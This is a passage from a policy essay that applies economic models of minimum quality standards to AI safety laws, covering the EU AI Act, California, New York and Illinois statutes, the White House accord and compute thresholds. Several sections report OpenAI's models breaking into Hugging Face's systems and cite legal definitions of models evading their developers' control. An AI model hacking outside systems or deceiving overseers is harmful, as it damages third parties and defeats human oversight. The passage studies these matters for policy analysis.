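With a floor of 0.10, the worse firm improves by about 2 per cent and stays at half the required quality, because the expected fine takes less than a tenth of its profit. Full compliance would turn that profit into a loss and drive the firm out. Weak enforcement can therefore protect buyers from a floor so strict that it would leave them with a single seller.

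The better firm meets the floor at every level in the table, but it also improves, partly to keep its distance from its rival and partly because the inspector might fail it by mistake. This second motive produces the paper's main result. Raising the floor by a point has the most effect on a firm whose quality is close to the floor, because that firm's inspection result is the most uncertain. The worse firm will almost certainly fail an inspection against a floor of 0.22, so raising the floor to 0.23 hardly changes its odds of passing. The better firm's odds change a lot, so it responds more.

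The ratio between the two qualities then rises, price competition weakens, and buyers pay more per unit of quality. Some of the lower-quality firm's customers end up worse off, and a few people stop buying. In the full-compliance model, by contrast, a stricter floor always brings the firms closer in quality as long as both stay in business.

In this example, raising the floor from 0.22 to 0.23 makes only about two or three people in every million stop buying, and that loss is relative to the slightly weaker floor, not to having no floor. In the paper's equations, the worse firm is always at least as likely to fail as the better one, so improving always saves it at least as much in fines. Because it starts from a much lower quality, the same incentive raises its quality by a larger proportion. The ratio of the better firm's quality to the worse firm's therefore stays below its level with no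 rule, however high the floor goes. If the fines do not drive either firm out, every buyer is better off with a weakly enforced floor than with none. Chen and Serfes's warning applies to governments that keep tightening a rule the worst firms already disregard.

A government in that position can raise the fine instead. At a floor of 0.22, increasing *k* from 0.002 to 0.0021 lowers the ratio from 5.110 to 5.103, because a higher fine matters most to a firm that is nearly sure to pay it. More accurate inspections lead the worse firm to improve when it is below the floor, but they let a firm safely above the floor cut its quality slightly, because it no longer needs a margin against the inspector's mistakes.

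In the nursing home evidence, the homes near the standard improved most, which fits the model. It also fits a simpler explanation, that homes just short of a rule can meet it cheaply. If fines rise faster than the shortfall, the worst firms have more reason to improve and the result weakens, although Chen and Serfes found an example with such fines in which the result still held.

### Trusting a floor that nobody enforces

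Chen and Serfes assume that buyers know each firm's quality even though the inspector does not, because customers use a service for long enough that good and bad days average out. Garella and Petrakis assume that many buyers do not know the quality but that every firm complies. A family choosing a nursing home may know little about the care and also face a home that breaks the rules, in which case the floor gives the family false assurance.

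Suppose that, in the example above, the government announces a floor of 0.30 but never enforces it, and buyers who lack better information believe that every product meets it. Under Garella and Petrakis's equations, the firms raise quality only from 0.109 to 0.126, because reassured buyers purchase more and that makes quality a little more profitable. Prices rise by 15 per cent and profits by 32 per cent, so the firms have an incentive to support the floor and oppose inspections. Judged by the quality they actually get, buyers are 12 per cent worse off than with no floor, since they pay more and buy too much of a product they overrate.

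False assurance can also lower quality when every firm complies, if buyers stop checking for themselves. Firms exceed a floor only because some customers notice, so a small loss of attention can cancel the gain from the floor. When half of buyers' signals are correct, the enforced floor of 0.10 raises both firms' quality from 0.109 to 0.115. If buyers check less because of the floor and that share falls to 47 per cent, quality is 0.108, lower than with no floor. If it falls to 30 per cent, both firms offer exactly the minimum.

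Reputation also leads firms to exceed a floor, though some firms cheat by selling lower quality than they are known for. In the usual account, a floor lowers the price of high-quality products, because a firm that cheats can cut quality only as far as the floor and so needs a smaller reward for staying honest. *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality* (Panzar and Savage, 2011) shows that the price need not fall when unexpected costs push some firms into cheating.

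A government that doubts it can enforce a floor could certify good firms instead. In *Certification and minimum quality standards*, Buehler and Schuett find that when few buyers are informed, firms will meet an ambitious standard to earn a certificate, and that this raises welfare more than a floor does because it deters fewer firms from entering. But a certificate is no easier to check than a floor, so a careless certifier can mislead buyers just as a poorly enforced floor can.

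## What AI safety laws require of developers

An AI safety law can require a developer to publish information, such as a safety framework in which it describes the dangers it tests for and the safeguards it will apply. It can require the developer to test its models or allow outside audits. It can also ban models below a set level of safety. Only the ban would be a floor on quality itself. Publishing and testing are inputs, like staffing ratios in child care, and a developer could do both thoroughly and still release a dangerous model.

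By January 2027, four laws will cover the most advanced models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Nearly all of the duties they impose on developers concern publishing or testing.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
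| Publishing | Technical documents, mostly for regulators | Safety framework and a report on each model | Same as California | Same as California |
| Testing | Required, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit |
| Required level of safety | None, except "adequate" cybersecurity | None | None | None |
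| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

### The European Union

The AI Act has the most demanding testing rules, which apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are roughly the models as capable as the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes a model is among them if its training used enough computing power. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its equipment from theft and attack.

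These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. It can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information.

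The Act doesn't define how low a systemic risk must be. The Commission's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, comes closer by having each signatory write down which risks it will accept and commit not to release a model whose risks exceed those limits. The signatory also has to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. When the Code came out in July 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

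The Code's condition for release is the closest thing in current law to a required level of safety, but each company sets its own level. The Commission could challenge criteria it considers too weak, so how strict the condition is in practice depends heavily on how willing the Commission is to do that.

Whether the Act covers models that a company never sells is also unsettled. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

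### California, New York and Illinois

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires every developer that has trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power to publish a short report with each new model, giving facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

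This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

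Developers have to report only some losses of control. They must report one that causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, they have to report an incident only if it did catastrophic harm, or if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California still has to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

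New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It requires the same frameworks and reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main difference in duties is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, so New York may be able to tighten its requirements without passing another law. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

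Illinois adds an annual independent audit, which its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires of every large developer from January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

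The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether that framework is strict enough to make the models safe, so a developer that promises little could pass every year.

The Illinois law also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating one of these models in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, starting a year earlier, in January 2027. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, though the state emergency agency may ask for more. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

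A developer that sells the same model everywhere has to meet the strictest rule on each point. It needs a California framework now, New York's 72-hour reporting from January 2027 and an Illinois audit from 2028. If it sells in Europe, it also needs the EU's testing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states share one basic template.

### Floors that developers write for themselves

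In California, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the state can fine it for breaking the framework. The developer has to describe its approach to ten topics, such as how it defines dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't prescribe the approach. A company that wrote in its framework that it seldom uses outside evaluators might still satisfy the law.

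Once a developer makes a promise, though, the law requires it to keep that promise, so each company's voluntary promises become its own legal floor. Those floors can be very different. A company that promises two tests and runs both has complied, while a company that promises ten and runs nine has broken the law despite doing far more testing.

Companies may respond by promising less. Michaelis and Ziesemer's appliance makers had a similar reason to hold back, because a government would later require products to match their best one. In California a developer can also weaken an existing framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This offers some protection, because customers, employees and journalists can compare the two versions, but how much depends on whether any of them care enough to act.

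SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger or a violation. Without audits, these employees may be the state's best source of information about whether a company is keeping its promises.

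This makes SB 53 more like the disclosure rules that Berk and van Binsbergen favour than a licence. But disclosure does little to protect people who don't buy the product, and most victims of an AI-assisted attack would not be the developer's customers.

### What the leading developers already did

The California legislature did not expect the publishing duty to change much for the leading developers. One of the law's findings is that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have one. Outside testing was common among the leading developers too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 5,000 hours of attempts to make the model misbehave,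 with partners that included the American and British governments' AI testing institutes.

The publishing duty requires little change from these companies. They had to adjust more to the deadlines for reporting incidents, the summaries of internal risks, and a state attorney general's new power to sue them for breaking their own promises. The publishing duty matters more to large developers with thin frameworks or none.

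Independent ratings suggest that the laws leave developers a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 per cent. Companies generally did not set numerical limits on the risk they would accept, or name the capabilities that would make them pause development.

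These scores measure documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. They still show that developers can meet a duty to have a framework with very different ones. A government that wanted to lift the weakest developers could require the best practices already in use somewhere in the industry, which would raise even the highest-scoring company from 35 to 52 per cent. No current law requires this, although the three state laws require developers to describe how they incorporate industry best practices.

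The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, which covers companies' conduct as well as their documents, also found a gap between the leading companies and the rest. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no other company got more than a D. The worst firms are therefore far enough behind that a real floor would matter.

Ziosi and colleagues instead describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies, since acting early could lock in rules that don't work and acting late could leave society exposed. On this view, a floor that changes little at first can still be useful if it helps the government decide where to set the next one. They know the subject well, but not all of them are disinterested, as one now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the incident reports.

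A company can publish a safety framework and still overrule the people who are worried, so the effect of publishing may be limited. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. SB 53 had been in force since January 2026. This doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law, and the warnings might have had even less effect without the law.

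### Whether the fines are large enough

In California the largest fine is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each fine is therefore less than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue, and much less than that for the leading developers. Smaller developers also have to publish and report, but the fines for failing to do so don't apply to them. Illinois has the same gap.

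Suppose a framework promises a test that costs $5 million for each model, and the state has an even chance of discovering that the developer skipped it. If that counts as one violation, the expected fine in California is at most $500,000, so skipping the test saves at least $4.5 million. An audit in Illinois might raise the chance of discovery to 90 per cent, but even with the $3 million fine for a repeat violation, the expected fine is $2.7 million, still less than the cost of the test. For a developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million, so a 1 per cent chance of paying it has an expected cost of €6 million, which is more than the test.

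A court might count each untested model, or each false statement about testing, as a separate violation. A lawsuit would also bring publicity and might worry business customers. But regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and the Commission has had its powers only since August. In Chen and Serfes's model of imperfect inspections, low fines kept the worse firm far below the floor, and the American state fines look low enough for the same to happen in AI.

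### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term Trump has adopted for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
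- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

On paper, the accord goes further than California's law, which doesn't require an outside audit. It is closer to the Illinois law, under which auditors will also have to assess a developer's internal controls from 2028. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters that it was only "a start". The text leaves open whether it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

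Existing law could give the accord some legal force. If a signatory falsely told the public that outside auditors had checked its controls against catastrophic risk, it could be making the kind of false statement that SB 53 prohibits.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what rules like the accord's could achieve. Three AI labs divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Each wants to be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and a catastrophe at any one would ruin all three. At the start, each lab puts 50 per cent into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, and the probability of a catastrophe is 75 per cent. That probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not a measured risk.

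If the accord leads every lab to raise its safety share to 25 per cent, fast progress becomes less dangerous, so the labs speed up and put 75 per cent into capability research. The probability of a catastrophe falls only to 53.6 per cent. It would be 4.1 per cent if a common rule also held every lab to the research share that is best for all three together. Economists would call the labs' response repositioning, because the rule improves one part of their conduct and they change another part that it leaves free.

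The size of this effect is doubtful. A lab that spends 25 per cent on safety and 75 per cent on capability research has nothing left for its customers. Labs in the model can do this because customer revenue doesn't affect their choices, but real companies need that revenue and would probably speed up less. Gan also points out that the model doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

### What Congress might change

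The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the White House to publish its framework for reviewing these models, so that Congress can use it to write a law.

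Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
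- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Among American proposals, giving a regulator the power to block a model comes closest to setting a floor on safety itself. The height of that floor would depend on what the regulator considers dangerous. With a power to block, the regulator must find a problem before it can stop a release. The MONITOR Act would instead require developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model.

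None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Developers would have to meet the stricter requirement on each point, so a federal law could raise the floor but not lower it. The White House's proposed legislative framework, by contrast, would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress followed that plan without writing equivalent duties, developers could be freed from obligations they already have in California.

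The states have also prepared for federal rules that match their own. California can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an at least substantially equivalent federal rule. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Illinois would accept a federal rule in place of its whole Act, but only if that rule also required equivalent independent audits.

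No federal floor will take effect soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if the Act became law in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028, several months after the Illinois audit requirement begins.

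## Floors that apply above a training-compute threshold

The European and American laws do not cover most AI models. Their main test of whether a model is advanced enough to be covered is a compute threshold, a minimum amount of computation used to train it.

Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. The model's training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

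Suppose a company rents 50,000 chips at $1.50 an hour each, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about six days and costs about $10 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 58 days and costs about $100 million.

Lawmakers like training compute as a threshold partly because a developer knows it before training starts, while nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) adds that compute is easier to quantify than the other inputs to AI development and tends to rise with a model's capabilities and potential risks. However, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no standard way to measure compute. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, for example, so two runs with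 the same FLOP count can differ a lot in cost and precision.

The laws use training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability. A thinner wall directly makes a boiler less safe, whereas more compute makes a model more likely to be capable of something dangerous. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that capability can also come from sources not included in training compute.

### Where the lines are

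The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. The EU also uses a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties.

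California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the fuller duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Rijo, and Illinois's law follows the same basic template. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which developers had to report to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

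Developers keep working on a model after the main training run, so the laws need a rule for modified models. California adds the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the model's total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

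### Japanese cars and the weight rule

A floor that applies only above a threshold gives firms a reason to change whatever the threshold measures. The best-known evidence comes from Japan's fuel-economy rules, which Ito and Sallee (2018) studied in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*. The rules set a target that fell in steps as a car's weight rose. Suppose cars below 1,200 kilograms must travel 18 kilometres per litre of fuel, and cars at or above that weight only 16. A 1,190-kilogram car that travels 17 kilometres per litre fails, but the manufacturer can make it pass by adding ten kilograms.

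Ito and Sallee counted car models at each weight and found clusters exactly where the target loosened. When the government later moved the steps to different weights, the clusters moved with them, which suggests that the rule caused them rather than something else, such as a popular size of chassis. Ito and Sallee estimate that the rule led manufacturers to make about 10 per cent of vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. The added weight worked against the rule's purpose, because heavier cars burn more fuel, and it made the cars more dangerous to people in other cars.

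American washing machines may have grown larger for a similar reason. Linking a target to a car's weight can still spread the cost of complying more evenly, as Ito and Sallee recognise. A single target for all cars would be very expensive for makers of large ones and easy for makers of small ones.

Car makers add weight to qualify for a looser target, but AI developers would use less training compute to stay below the legal threshold and avoid its duties altogether.

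### A developer near the line

Suppose duties costing $5 million apply to any model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute costs $10 million per 10²⁵ FLOP. If *x* is the model's training compute in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, it will earn 120 × ln(*x*) million dollars, so each doubling of compute adds about $83 million. With no rule, the developer's profit is

120 ln(*x*) − 10*x*

which is highest at *x* = 12, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer could instead stop at the line and accept a weaker model. It could also stop at the line and spend $21 million on better data and training methods, which in this example would make the smaller run as good as the bigger one.

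| Choice | Revenue | Training and research | Duties | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no rule | $298.2m | $120m | – | $178.2m |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the rule | $298.2m | $120m | $5m | $173.2m |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, weaker model | $276.3m | $100m | – | $176.3m |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, better methods | $298.2m | $121m | – | $177.2m |

With the rule, the developer does best by stopping at the threshold and paying for better methods. Those methods cost $1 million more than the compute they save, so the developer would buy them only to avoid the rule. If they cost $15 million, the developer would adopt them with or without the rule, and the model would be under the threshold because of an ordinary gain in efficiency. An outsider who saw only the finished model could not tell the two cases apart.

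If the better methods are unavailable, the developer trains the weaker model, giving up $1.9 million of profit to avoid $5 million of duties. Developers with larger or smaller markets face the same choice, and in this example all those whose best model would take between 1.0 and 1.33 × 10²⁶ FLOP stop at the threshold, leaving a cluster there and a gap above it. If the duties cost $20 million, the gap extends to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

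A developer can stay below the threshold by training a weaker model. That model may be somewhat less dangerous, so this kind of avoidance can do a little good. A developer with better methods can instead use less compute to build an equally capable model, and so avoid the duties. If those duties include tests that would have led it to fix something, the models people use are less safe on average than legislators intended, though no less safe than with no law.

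Developers have more reason to keep a model below the threshold when the duties above it cost more. California's duties are mostly about publishing, which is cheap next to a $100 million training run. A large developer that has already trained one model above the threshold needs a framework anyway, so keeping its next model below saves little more than the cost of that model's report and any tests the developer committed to in the framework. The EU's testing duties are more expensive, but its threshold is so low that a leading developer would have to give up a great deal of compute to stay under it.

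### Whether developers are staying under the line

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop to a shift toward post-training, although the release came within days of the EU's duties taking effect, which could suggest avoidance. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it skills such as reasoning. Until recently, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much more post-training worthwhile, and OpenAI got better returns by putting compute there. It could not yet expand post-training enough to match GPT-4.5's total, and expanding it on a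 model as large as GPT-4.5 would have run into limits on time and on compute for experiments.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. They include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) notes that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training. California's law also counts post-training, so most of these models are probably below its threshold.

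That looks like efficiency rather than avoidance. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, and a developer trying to escape California's rules would have no reason to go far below the threshold. Anthropic is also asking for a threshold ten times lower, which it expects would cover more of its own models. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If so, Anthropic is already a covered developer and would gain little by keeping its other models under the threshold.

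Neither case shows a developer holding back a model to avoid a rule, but the evidence is too thin to rule it out elsewhere. Ito and Sallee could see every car's weight, but AI companies usually keep their compute totals secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders have to estimate them, and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two cannot show whether a model is just above or just below a threshold. Secrecy would matter less to a regulator that could demand the records, as the European Commission can. There are also far fewer advanced AI models than car models, and the thresholds have not been in force for long.

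### How many models will cross

Compute thresholds are fixed, while training runs keep growing. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many publicly released models would exceed each threshold. They first projected the total compute used for AI worldwide, with a median growth rate of 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They divided this training compute between large and small models roughly as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one received about 90 per cent of that year's training compute.

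The table gives their median forecasts and the range they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number. The first two columns of figures count all models released so far, and the last counts only that year's new models.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
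| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models each law covers may differ from these figures, because some of the models will be Chinese ones that nobody offers in Europe or America, and companies that modify existing models could add to the total. The data include only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or expensive, so Kumar and Manning expect their medians to be somewhat low.

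They checked the method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 per cent range. This is limited support, because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. For 2024, they forecast 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the actual count of 24. That isn't surprising, because they had fixed the size of that year's largest model at its known value.

At the time of the forecast, about 30 public models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and two were above 10²⁶. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. That was already near the bottom of the forecast range for the end of the year, so the count was growing about as expected.

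The number of models above the higher threshold may be growing more slowly. If one of the three leading developers trained most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP, the median forecast of 24 models above that threshold by the end of this year may be too high. McCandlish's statement covers only Anthropic, and other developers may be less efficient, so it does not settle the count. But it does show that a model can now be among the best in the world without crossing the threshold. This undermines the idea behind the forecast, that a government can learn how many advanced models it has to deal with by counting those above a threshold.

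The number of companies also matters, because a safety framework covers a company rather than a single model. The 33 models came from 12 developers. At the same ratio, 165 models would come from 60 developers, many of them probably too small to meet an American revenue test.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The law would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic had earlier supported California's law, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as a starting point.

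In October, a draft bill based on the proposal leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the company had turned its framework into legislative language and shared it with a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the draft on 17 October in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". Sacks said that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reported in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

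Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that the leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, so the proposed threshold is about 100 times too low and would cover developers of much less capable systems. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he also argued that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers, giving established companies an advantage.

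Duties that cost the same for every company weigh more on smaller ones. A $5 million cost takes 1 per cent of revenue from a company with $500 million and 10 per cent from a company with $50 million. Whatever its motives, Anthropic could therefore gain from a rule that burdened its smaller rivals.

But Anthropic's framework exempts small companies. A start-up that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, earns $50 million and spends $200 million on research would have no duties under it. If the bill keeps that exemption, Sacks's objection is mainly about the future. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $10 million, which many software companies could already afford. As AI revenue spreads through the industry, more of them will meet both the compute and size tests, so Sacks's warning about what will "eventually" happen has some merit.

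McCandlish's statement weakens the other half of the objection. Most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed line, not 100 times. Sacks could still be right about the very largest models. But a line near 10²⁷ to catch only those would miss other models that advanced the frontier this year.

McCandlish also said that relying only on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. The models in that incident were OpenAI's, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so OpenAI would need to confirm this claim. Even with a lower threshold, California might not have required a report of the break-in.

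McCandlish expects a threshold lower than California's to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two thresholds. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although it would also cover competitors that are now below California's threshold.

Other critics thought the draft bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Mowshowitz objects that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a release. These complaints are about what the bill requires, while Sacks's are about which companies it covers, so Congress could answer both with a bill that covers fewer companies and demands more of them.

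### Moving the line

A government could change the threshold as technology changes. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold. In California, a state department will recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. One reason to raise it is that training runs are growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, many of them well behind the best. But developers are also learning to get more capability from each operation, so a model as dangerous as last year's best may need much less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that newer methods would let a developer build an equally good model with a third as much. If so, an equivalent model would now be right at California's threshold,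 and the next improvement would take it below.

Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, since the floor would then apply to many more models. Kumar and Manning's median estimates for the end of 2026 put 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 77 above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which makes it easier for a regulator to plan, although the range around that forecast is wide. The drawback is that the threshold is not based on danger. If the largest run grows from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, the threshold rises from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so a 10²⁶ FLOP model would be covered if released in the first year but not in the second.

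Such a threshold would also let one company's decision change its rivals' duties. If the leader trained a giant model, its smaller rivals would no longer have to meet the floor, whereas under Japan's Top Runner programme a leader's improvement tightens the floor.

### Testing the company's size

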